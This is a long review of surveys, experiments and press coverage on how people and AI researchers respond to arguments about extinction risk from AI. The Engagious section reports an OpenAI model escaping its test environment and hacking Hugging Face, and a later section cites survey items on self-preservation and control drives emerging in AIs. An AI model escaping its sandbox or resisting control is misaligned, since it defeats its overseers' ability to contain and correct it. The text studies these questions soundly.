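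### The reasons people give for disagreeing

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is abstract in that it doesn't mention a particular system, mechanism or date, but its wording is plain. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

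For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, David Moss and colleagues asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. They sorted the replies of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and a reply could belong to more than one.

- 36% thought that other problems mattered more, often naming climate change.
- 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction.
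- 21.6% thought that AI was not a threat yet.
- 8.8% expected people to keep AI under control, and another 8.8% mentioned its benefits.
- 5% thought AI incapable of such harm, for example because it has no emotions.
- 2.9%, or about ten people, called the idea science fiction.

None of these headings covers complaints about vague language or missing examples. Many objectors thought the conclusion was too extreme. Some said they worried about AI as a tool for governments or criminals, but not as a cause of extinction. Others judged the danger by the machines they knew. One couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably, and concluded that "we're not close to this". Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed since then.

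People therefore mention both the extremity of the conclusion and the weakness of AI at the time when they explain their views, but not style. However, people are often unaware of what has influenced them, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged. A reader who would have taken a worked example seriously may write "that won't happen" without noticing that an example was missing. The statement also compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which invited people to object to the comparison, and the 36% might have been much lower for a sentence about AI alone. Younger objectors were more likely than older ones to say that other problems came first, by 43% to 28%.

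Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people dismissed the risk simply because AI could not yet cause extinction. Early writers on AI risk had argued that work on the problem must start long before the danger arrives, but the CAIS statement left that argument out. A longer, more abstract case might have persuaded more of these people than one short, plain sentence did.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

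A stronger version of the objection that other problems matter more is that talk of extinction makes people neglect the damage AI already does. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, also quotes a *Washington Post* article that dismissed existential risk from AI as "purely hypothetical" and as the product of thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture".

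According to Swoboda and colleagues, the charge of distraction requires talk of extinction to have some effect, such as drawing in investment or giving technology executives more prominence, and that effect to take attention away from present harms. Both links are open to doubt. For example, investment and talk of extinction increased together, but ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have led to more worry about where AI was heading.

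The distraction charge also fits poorly with the complaint that the early writing was too abstract, because a text has to interest people to distract them. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes a scholar in the arts and humanities who thought that Bostrom's book and a similar one by the physicist Max Tegmark had "wonderful stories" in them. The scholar said these stories made the subject very easy to talk about but did not show that it was the greatest risk. On this view, the thought experiments were too vivid. Both complaints could be right about different readers, since engineers might find the paperclip machine unreal while newspaper readers might find it hard to forget, but the complaints call for opposite remedies.

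In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the charge in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

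The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. The rise in the third was smaller and could have been due to chance.

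One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But the three experiments had 69 planned hypotheses between them, so some would appear positive by chance, and after correcting for this the result fell just short of significance. The larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

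So reading about extinction does not make the average person care less about bias or job losses, at least for the first few minutes. But the critics were mostly worried about editors, funders and governments, whose time and money are limited. A study participant can rate both dangers highly, but a minister who spends a summit on one has less time for the other. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

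In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the experiments, the University of Zurich wrote that people distinguish between "abstract scenarios" and "specific tangible problems". This distinction is about subject rather than style, because Hoes and Gilardi deliberately removed differences in style by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Even when all the headlines were written in the same style, the public worried more about bias and lost jobs than about extinction.

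### Changing the words and keeping the content

The reverse experiment keeps the content the same and changes the wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this with language that makes machines sound human. Of its 815 American participants, 718 read seven or eight pages of published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. In one version, nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The other 97 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

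Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare answers from before and after the reading. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence of no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included loss of control, the replacement of workers and AI's overall effect on society.

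The articles about catastrophe changed some opinions. There was overwhelming evidence that readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and good evidence that they lost confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). However, the questions about testing differed before and after, and this group had no comparison group of its own, so the different questions may explain part of the lost confidence. Oddly, the articles had no clear effect on whether readers expected humans to lose control of AI, though with only 97 readers that result was inconclusive.

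Of all these studies, this one comes closest to separating style from substance, and substance had the larger effect. The result matches the laboratory work on the Roe River, in which changing the wording but not the facts had almost no effect. But human-sounding language is only one element of style, and a text that describes machines as thinking and deciding can be either abstract or concrete. Hou and colleagues also used neutral explanatory articles. Wording might matter more in a warning, or when people see it every day for years.

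### Jobs against extinction

Campaigners often cite a different study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), as evidence for concrete messages. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons had modest appeal, and existential risk ranked last.

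The study used best-worst scoring. In each question, a participant saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling, judged by how likely they were to prompt actions such as signing a petition. Suppose, for example, that three people see the same four messages and choose as follows.

| | Most compelling | Least compelling |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Jobs | Extinction |
| Second person | Children | Extinction |
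| Third person | Jobs | Weapons |

The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. The jobs message scores 2/3, or 0.67, while children scores 0.33, weapons −0.33 and extinction −0.67. In the real study, each person answered 15 such questions, so participants saw each message about 3,500 times in total, which is ample for ranking the 18 messages reliably.

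The method forces people to choose, which is useful for a campaign that can afford only one advertisement. But the scores always add up to zero, so they cannot show whether a message works. All three people in the example might have signed a petition after reading the extinction message alone, or none of them might have signed after reading any of the four. People in the AI Impacts survey also rated the music argument highly although it had little to do with the danger, which is another reason for caution.

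Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that people respond to "what feels concrete and immediate", but their study mostly varied the theme. To test concreteness, they would have needed both concrete and abstract messages on each theme. For jobs, an abstract message could be "AI may reduce the demand for labour" and a concrete one "A bank in Ohio replaced its loan clerks in March". For extinction, they could have compared an abstract warning with a story about a particular laboratory and a particular virus. Comparing jobs with extinction changes the size of the harm, its familiarity, its likelihood and its distance in time all at once.

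Some of their results don't fit the explanation. One mental health message was a small personal story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The story is easy to picture and close to daily life, but it did so badly that it dragged down the average for its whole theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which few Americans have encountered, did better than those about mental health. Across the themes of jobs and children, stating the risk plainly worked better than emotional storytelling. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the tactic.

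Only three of the messages tested were about existential risk, so a better-written one might have done well. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Public opinion has also continued to change. By September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

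The study was meant to find out how to mobilize people. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and the other contributors came from Seismic, the consultancy Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously and hope that a campaign about everyday harms will produce safety tests, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, but they recognize that it might produce only age limits for chatbots. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the theme that tested best may not bring many people to a protest.

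### A real case in place of famous names

The research firm Engagious came closer to testing a concrete example against a more abstract appeal, partly by accident. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, which shows the researchers which passages they like.

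The July script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, full details emerged about how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings of danger that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

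Conservatives were harder to persuade. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If a short account of one incident can persuade people whom three years of warnings did not, it is a powerful kind of message.

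But Engagious changed several things at once. The second script also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which participants received better. And it admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. That admission alone may have made sceptics more receptive. Participants responded by naming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, the associations that Yudkowsky had tried to keep out of the discussion, but they still seem to have found the danger more believable.

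Focus groups are also small, and people in them hear one another's reactions. Engagious was looking for a script that would win support for safety rules, and it tested that script against an opposing one it described as full of weak arguments. Its finding is a good reason to run an experiment in which a few thousand people read scripts that differ only in whether they cite the executives or the incident.

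In the first round, people had supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaigner who wants only those policies may not need the argument about extinction in any style.

### Where the results clash

| Study | What differed between groups or over time | What the researchers measured | Main weakness for judging style |
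|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Seven news items, each before and after | Estimated chance of extinction, concern, spontaneous mention of AI | Outlet, speaker and argument varied together |
| AI Impacts | Eleven arguments, with and without counterarguments | Estimated chance of disaster, how compelling the argument was | About 45 people per argument |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after one event | Estimated chance of disaster, confidence, priority | Self-selected audience, no control group |
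| Johanna | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article, or none | Perceived risk, support for regulation and a pause | One article for each tone |
| Rethink Priorities | Nothing | Reasons for rejecting one sentence | People may not know their real reasons |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Subject of the headlines, in a uniform style | Capability, likelihood and impact of harms | Style held constant on purpose |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-sounding or neutral wording | Thirteen opinions about AI | Abstraction not varied |
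| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme of the message | Relative power to prompt action | Theme and concreteness mixed together |
| Engagious | Two versions of a script | Reactions in focus groups | Several changes at once, small groups |

The studies found different effects from appeals to authority. Items featuring professors did well in the Observatory's study, but expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts study, and the executives failed with conservatives. The professors on CNN and CNBC were explaining a danger to viewers who mostly trusted the channel, whereas the AI Impacts argument relied on the experts' number and the July script on the fame of people selling the product. Perhaps the results differ because a speaker's standing can help an argument but can't replace one.

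Extinction also looks like a strong message in some studies and a weak one in others because the studies measured different things. In the two that measured changes in belief, Yudkowsky's article raised estimates by 11 points and the Zurich headlines made a catastrophe seem more possible. Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people preferred to act on, and existential risk came last. The results are compatible because someone can come to think extinction twice as likely as before and still care more about keeping their job.

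The hardest conflict to explain is between two short, concrete stories. The account of the Hugging Face incident persuaded people who had resisted famous names, while the line about the AI therapist was one of the least persuasive messages in its study. The incident was a public event involving a named company, and it was direct evidence for the claim that AI systems can escape control. The therapist story had no name or date, and readers couldn't tell whether it had happened to anyone.

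## What AI researchers and engineers said when asked

AI researchers knew more about AI than the people in the message tests and had more at stake. Since 2015 they have given their views in interviews, polls and two small reading tests. Many dislike philosophical or speculative writing about AI and prefer texts by colleagues. But when they explain why they doubt the danger, they mostly say that dangerous AI is far off or that engineers will solve the problem along the way.

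### Overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, told an interviewer that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The remark is the sceptics' best-known line. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* (Siegel, 2015), which relayed the interview to roboticists that February, includes a longer version. In it, Ng imagined that centuries from now people might have settled Mars and be dying of its pollution, and that someone might ask how he could fail to care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

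Ng kept using the comparison. At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he applied it to "killer robots", and Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't mind other people setting up committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. He also applied it to "evil superintelligence" in a written answer in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adding that AI was still very limited.

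The line is itself a vivid thought experiment. Ng objected that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he didn't know how to work on it productively. He did not complain that the arguments were vague. But a different kind of writing could help with the second objection, and sixteen months later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did so by listing things to work on.

Ng talked about evil machines and killer robots, although Bostrom and Omohundro had argued that a machine could be dangerous without being evil. Either he had not absorbed their main point or he was answering people who hadn't. Perhaps people easily turn an argument about agents in general into a film plot when they retell it, but a few remarks by one man can't establish that.

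Other researchers disagreed with Ng. The 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded to a list of unworried experts with a list of worried ones. The second list was limited to people who had made several strong statements on the subject and were either full professors with many highly cited papers or respected scientists at large companies. Such lists show that eminent people held both views, but not how many held each.

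Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to count them. In March 2016 the field's main scholarly society, the AAAI, sent his one-question poll to 193 of its fellows, an honour for long and significant contributions. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies as percentages, which work out as follows:

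- Nobody chose the next 10 years.
- 6 people (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years.
- 54 people (67.5%) chose more than 25 years.
- 20 people (25%) chose never.

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and in his September article he wrote that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had not asked them whether it was, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. He and Dafoe wrote that by the same reasoning people should ignore the worst risks of climate change, and that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

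Dafoe and Russell preferred an earlier survey that did include a question about harm. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to the hundred most cited living AI authors. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence than Etzioni's, but "on balance bad" covers much milder outcomes than extinction. Müller and Bostrom also ranked authors by citations over all years, which favours people with long careers.

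Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. The exchange was about dates, polling and whose experts counted. Dafoe and Russell attributed the influence of *Superintelligence* to "its clear explanation" of the danger, so at least some specialists found the most famous of the abstract texts clear.

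### The same questions, seven years apart

In the same year as Etzioni's poll, Grace led the first of a series of much larger surveys of AI researchers. One question gave Russell's argument for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *SSC Journal Club* reports that 11% thought the problem was not real and 19% thought it was not important, leaving about 70% who said yes. The blog described Russell's argument as basically the standard one made by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, "framed in a very normal-sounding and non-threatening way".

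This result suggests that most researchers could accept the argument in calm, general language, without an incident or a scenario with specific dates. It doesn't show how much the calm language helped, because no other group of researchers read the same case in Yudkowsky's words. The question also carried Russell's name, and his reputation as an eminent computer scientist may have influenced the answers.

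Grace's team asked researchers nearly identical questions again in 2022 and 2023, so the surveys can show whether the arguments gained acceptance as AI improved. Researchers rated how likely a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The table compares their answers with their forecasts, using figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

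| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument broadly correct? (median answer) | Even chance | Even chance | Even chance |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which they have a 50% chance of being able to do every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

In the year that brought ChatGPT, researchers' forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, but their typical opinion of the argument did not change. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was also the same in 2023 as in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. So up to 2023, better machines changed researchers' views on when AI would reach these abilities more than their views on whether it was dangerous. The medians are imprecise, however. "Even chance" covered everything from 41% to 60%, and 5%, the usual answer on extinction,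 is a round number that people may pick when they mean "unlikely but possible".

Medians also don't show how much researchers disagree. Slate Star Codex noted that in 2016 several researchers were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others put the chance at 20% or less by 2100. For one of the 2023 questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, Kestin and Soares report a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority of the 1,321 people who answered it gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

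In the last two rows of the table, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every job about 70 years later than every task, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The more concrete question thus received the less alarming answer. Before answering the question about jobs, researchers had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing particular jobs may have reminded them of particular obstacles. But only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and Grace and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the gap.

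### Ninety-seven conversations

Interviews can capture reasoning that surveys usually miss. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments about AI risk and asked what they thought. All but five came from a random sample of people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Gates did not mention AI safety in the invitation, but the response rate was very low, and the people who agreed to talk were probably friendlier than average. The *AI Risk Discussions* website published 83 of the transcripts.

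Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI as capable as people across the board. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. They split fairly evenly over whether the alignment problem was a valid concern, and gave these common reasons for doubting it:

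- Researchers would solve it in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, and civilization survives them.
- Companies would test their systems and add safeguards before release.
- Nobody would design an objective that caused the problem.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

They split in the same way over instrumental convergence. The doubters expected either that designers would avoid objectives with this effect or that people and other AI systems would monitor AI systems for it. Seventeen of the 97 worried more about people misusing AI. These objections concern the content of the argument, so a clearer text could answer some of them, but clarity alone could not remove them.

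*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) had already collected about 35 published objections. None is that the arguments are too abstract, but two are close to it. One is that there is no obvious path from current AI to AGI. The other is that a real AI is not "pulled at random" from the space of possible minds, which is a fair reply to Yudkowsky's map of that space. A third objection, that AI safety researchers don't write code, is about their credibility. But Yampolskiy, who believes in the danger and compares some doubters to climate-change deniers, was collecting published reasons for rejecting a claim, so the list would miss readers who gave up on a difficult text after a few pages.

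In Gates's interviews, 55 researchers discussed whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Some of the others said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems, which was the one direct request for concrete evidence in the interviews. Few good examples existed in early 2022. These researchers were explaining what would make alignment worth their time, though, and a researcher can believe the argument for AI risk without wanting to work on it.

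When Gates's team followed up five or six months later, 51% of participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. The team had no comparison group, and people may exaggerate to please a friendly interviewer. Even so, Gates mostly used the old general arguments. In a conversation, researchers can raise the objection that matters to them and hear a reply, which readers of Bostrom's paper could not do.

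### Which texts they liked

Gates and a colleague, Collin Burns, then ran the study that comes closest to testing the effect of style. They had 28 randomly selected authors from three machine-learning conferences rate a set of introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

Researchers liked Steinhardt's *More is different for AI* most, followed by a talk by Gates about the interviews and an article by Sam Bowman, a language-model researcher, and then pieces by Russell and by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. They tended not to like an essay by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, and they liked a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith least. In their comments, they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they objected to philosophical approaches,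 speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction.

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical texts written by and for people in machine learning. They also observed that the work of Cotra and Carlsmith was popular among effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. An introduction that convinces effective altruists may therefore be a poor choice for engineers.

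Readers of the results soon pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, so the winner was also one of the least controversial texts. One reader remarked that an article with nothing to do with AI risk could have won. Cotra and Carlsmith argued for the conclusion that many researchers reject, so lower agreement ratings were to be expected. On this view, the researchers disliked the content more than the presentation.

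The ranking does not fit that view perfectly either. Gates's talk was entirely about alignment and existential risk, and it tied for second place. In it, Gates described what other researchers had said and took their objections seriously, which may be why this audience enjoyed it. But the participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. The winning text does not fit the simplest account of style either, since Steinhardt was arguing that engineers should take thought experiments more seriously.

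Another reader suspected that the authors' status explained the comments. The same sentence may seem deep when a respected colleague writes it and "speculative" when a stranger does. This reader proposed repeating the test with the names swapped, so that some people would see a well-known machine-learning researcher's name on Cotra's essay. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted that there was the money or access to test it. Status alone would not explain why Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, came behind Gates, who was not an AI researcher.

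Gates and Burns had 28 participants, so texts ranked next to each other could easily swap places in a second test. They also did not ask anyone whether a text had changed their mind. Their test is good evidence about what researchers enjoy reading, but it doesn't show whether a researcher who enjoys Steinhardt ends up more worried than one who struggles through Carlsmith.

### A term few knew and a claim half accepted

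Field's survey of 111 AI experts did measure beliefs before and after reading. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and about 10% responded. Each person read a short passage chosen at random from four:

1. Russell explaining the alignment problem.
2. A warning from 2000 by the computer scientist Bill Joy that dwells mainly on other technologies.
3. A vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.
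4. A *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, without any mention of AGI or extinction, as a baseline.

People became very slightly more concerned on average, but Field could not detect a reliable effect or a difference between the passages. Field took this as a sign that experts have firm worldviews and resist changing them, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. A comparison between two groups of that size would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. Research on other subjects suggests that wording rarely has an effect even a quarter that large.

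The written complaints are more informative. One person found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, and a third compared a scenario, evidently Aschenbrenner's, with the forecasts of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Carlsmith's philosophical report and Aschenbrenner's near-future story are written very differently, but researchers complained that both kinds of text lacked evidence. They rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing.

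Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain terms. Field wrote in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. So at least 37% had heard of the term, plus anyone in the 63% who recognized the name. Among academics, 70% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

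Most of these experts had not come across the jargon, but 51% accepted roughly the claim it stands for. Field asked them whether they agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", which is close to what Omohundro told the builders in Memphis.

Similarly, 77% (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably do so if they thought the danger was real but the warnings were excessive. The word "catastrophic" also covers AI-assisted terrorism or war, so someone could agree that researchers should be concerned without believing that a machine would ever resist its makers.

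People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggested that doubt about the danger may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, better communication should reduce the doubt. But the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried sought out the research, or if some people's work made them both more familiar with it and more worried.

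Field's sample included a few safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that had supported the survey, who know the terms from their work. Suppose that 20 people were familiar with scalable oversight and that three of them (15%) agreed with the statement about turning AIs off. If eight of the 20 were safety researchers who all rejected it, then three of the other twelve would have agreed, or 25%, which is much closer to 41%.

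Grace's surveys are inconclusive on this. In 2023, researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. But *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found in the 2022 data that those who had thought more about these effects were more likely to see an existential risk and to want more safety research. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by teaching the ideas to a random half of a group of researchers and asking the whole group for their views some months later.

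### Whom the arguments attracted

The evidence suggests that newcomers were easier to win over. In the 2022 data, researchers with five years' experience or less rated the danger from advanced AI higher than their seniors did. Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student who talked to more than a hundred academics about AI safety, had the same impression. He found that explaining worked better than trying to convince, and recommended sending people papers that other academics had already accepted.

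Junior researchers have less invested in the way their field works, which fits the idea that readers' interests affect their response. But they also trained when AI was improving quickly, and some may have heard the arguments before learning of the field's contempt for them. None of the studies can distinguish between these explanations.

Many people drawn to the arguments may not have found them through the founding texts. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. Someone who worked on the survey guessed from the timing of the replies that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos that explain the ideas in everyday language. Academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews and specific problems to work on, while people in industry were more interested in jobs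 and internships. The survey covered only people already drawn to the subject, so it doesn't measure how many others read a little of Bostrom and took no further interest.

### What worries researchers most

The largest survey of AI researchers gives a very different impression from Grace's. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from summer 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and grouped the answers by topic. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype.

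Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% advanced AI, 1.6% safety in general and 1% human disempowerment, all of which could count as the same worry. Counting them would bring the total to at most 12%, since some answers may fall into more than one category.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticized Grace's survey for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, because this treats them as forecasters and gives them no other way to describe a worry. They say the field has put speculative dangers ahead of immediate ones, citing a 2024 study of the culture of AI safety by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, and they see their own result as a corrective. Others have objected to Grace's choice of respondents. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that the survey left out the main conferences on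 AI and ethics.

AI Impacts replied that O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for Grace's in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they wrote to. Grace also paid participants and kept the topic vague in the invitation, which should have made her sample more representative.

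The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is certain to happen. Grace's question brings extinction to mind and O'Donovan's doesn't, so the results suggest that by 2024 many researchers accepted the possibility when asked about it but seldom raised it themselves.

Researchers' expectations about the technology partly explain who raised existential risk. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was named by 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Gates had also found in the interviews that the people who accepted the arguments tended to be those who expected AGI to arrive. Nine years after Ng's remark, a specialist among O'Donovan's respondents was still using films to describe the claim, ruling out worrying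 about a rogue superintelligence "in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario".

Only a minority in the field had called for a slowdown when Ng and Etzioni were dismissing the danger, but by late 2026 the mood had changed. More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2024, only 9% of O'Donovan's respondents had thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The questions are too different for the two figures to measure a trend, since someone can think a technology is beneficial overall and still want it to arrive more slowly.

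The language of the warnings had not become noticeably more concrete. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His wording was about as abstract as Omohundro's in 2008, though he placed the risk in the near term.

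## What news coverage made of the arguments

Far more people have read a news story about dangerous AI than have read Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The fear of losing control of AI spread in newspapers while the arguments for it were still abstract. Reporters often left out those arguments and wrote instead about famous people who believed the conclusion, and about films.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

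Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found over 8,000, and three paid online workers read each one, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked any hopes or concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or loss of control.

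By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Between 2009 and 2016, AI articles also more than quadrupled as a share of everything the newspaper published, according to a summary of the study, HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

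The measure of fear is rough. Thirty years of articles contained only 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year, so a handful of stories could shift the trend. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, 19% of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Their definition of loss of control also listed "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples. Skynet is the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and *Ex Machina* is a film about a robot that outwits its maker. Anyone working from that definition would recognize a story about a killer robot more easily than a dry summary of Bostrom's book.

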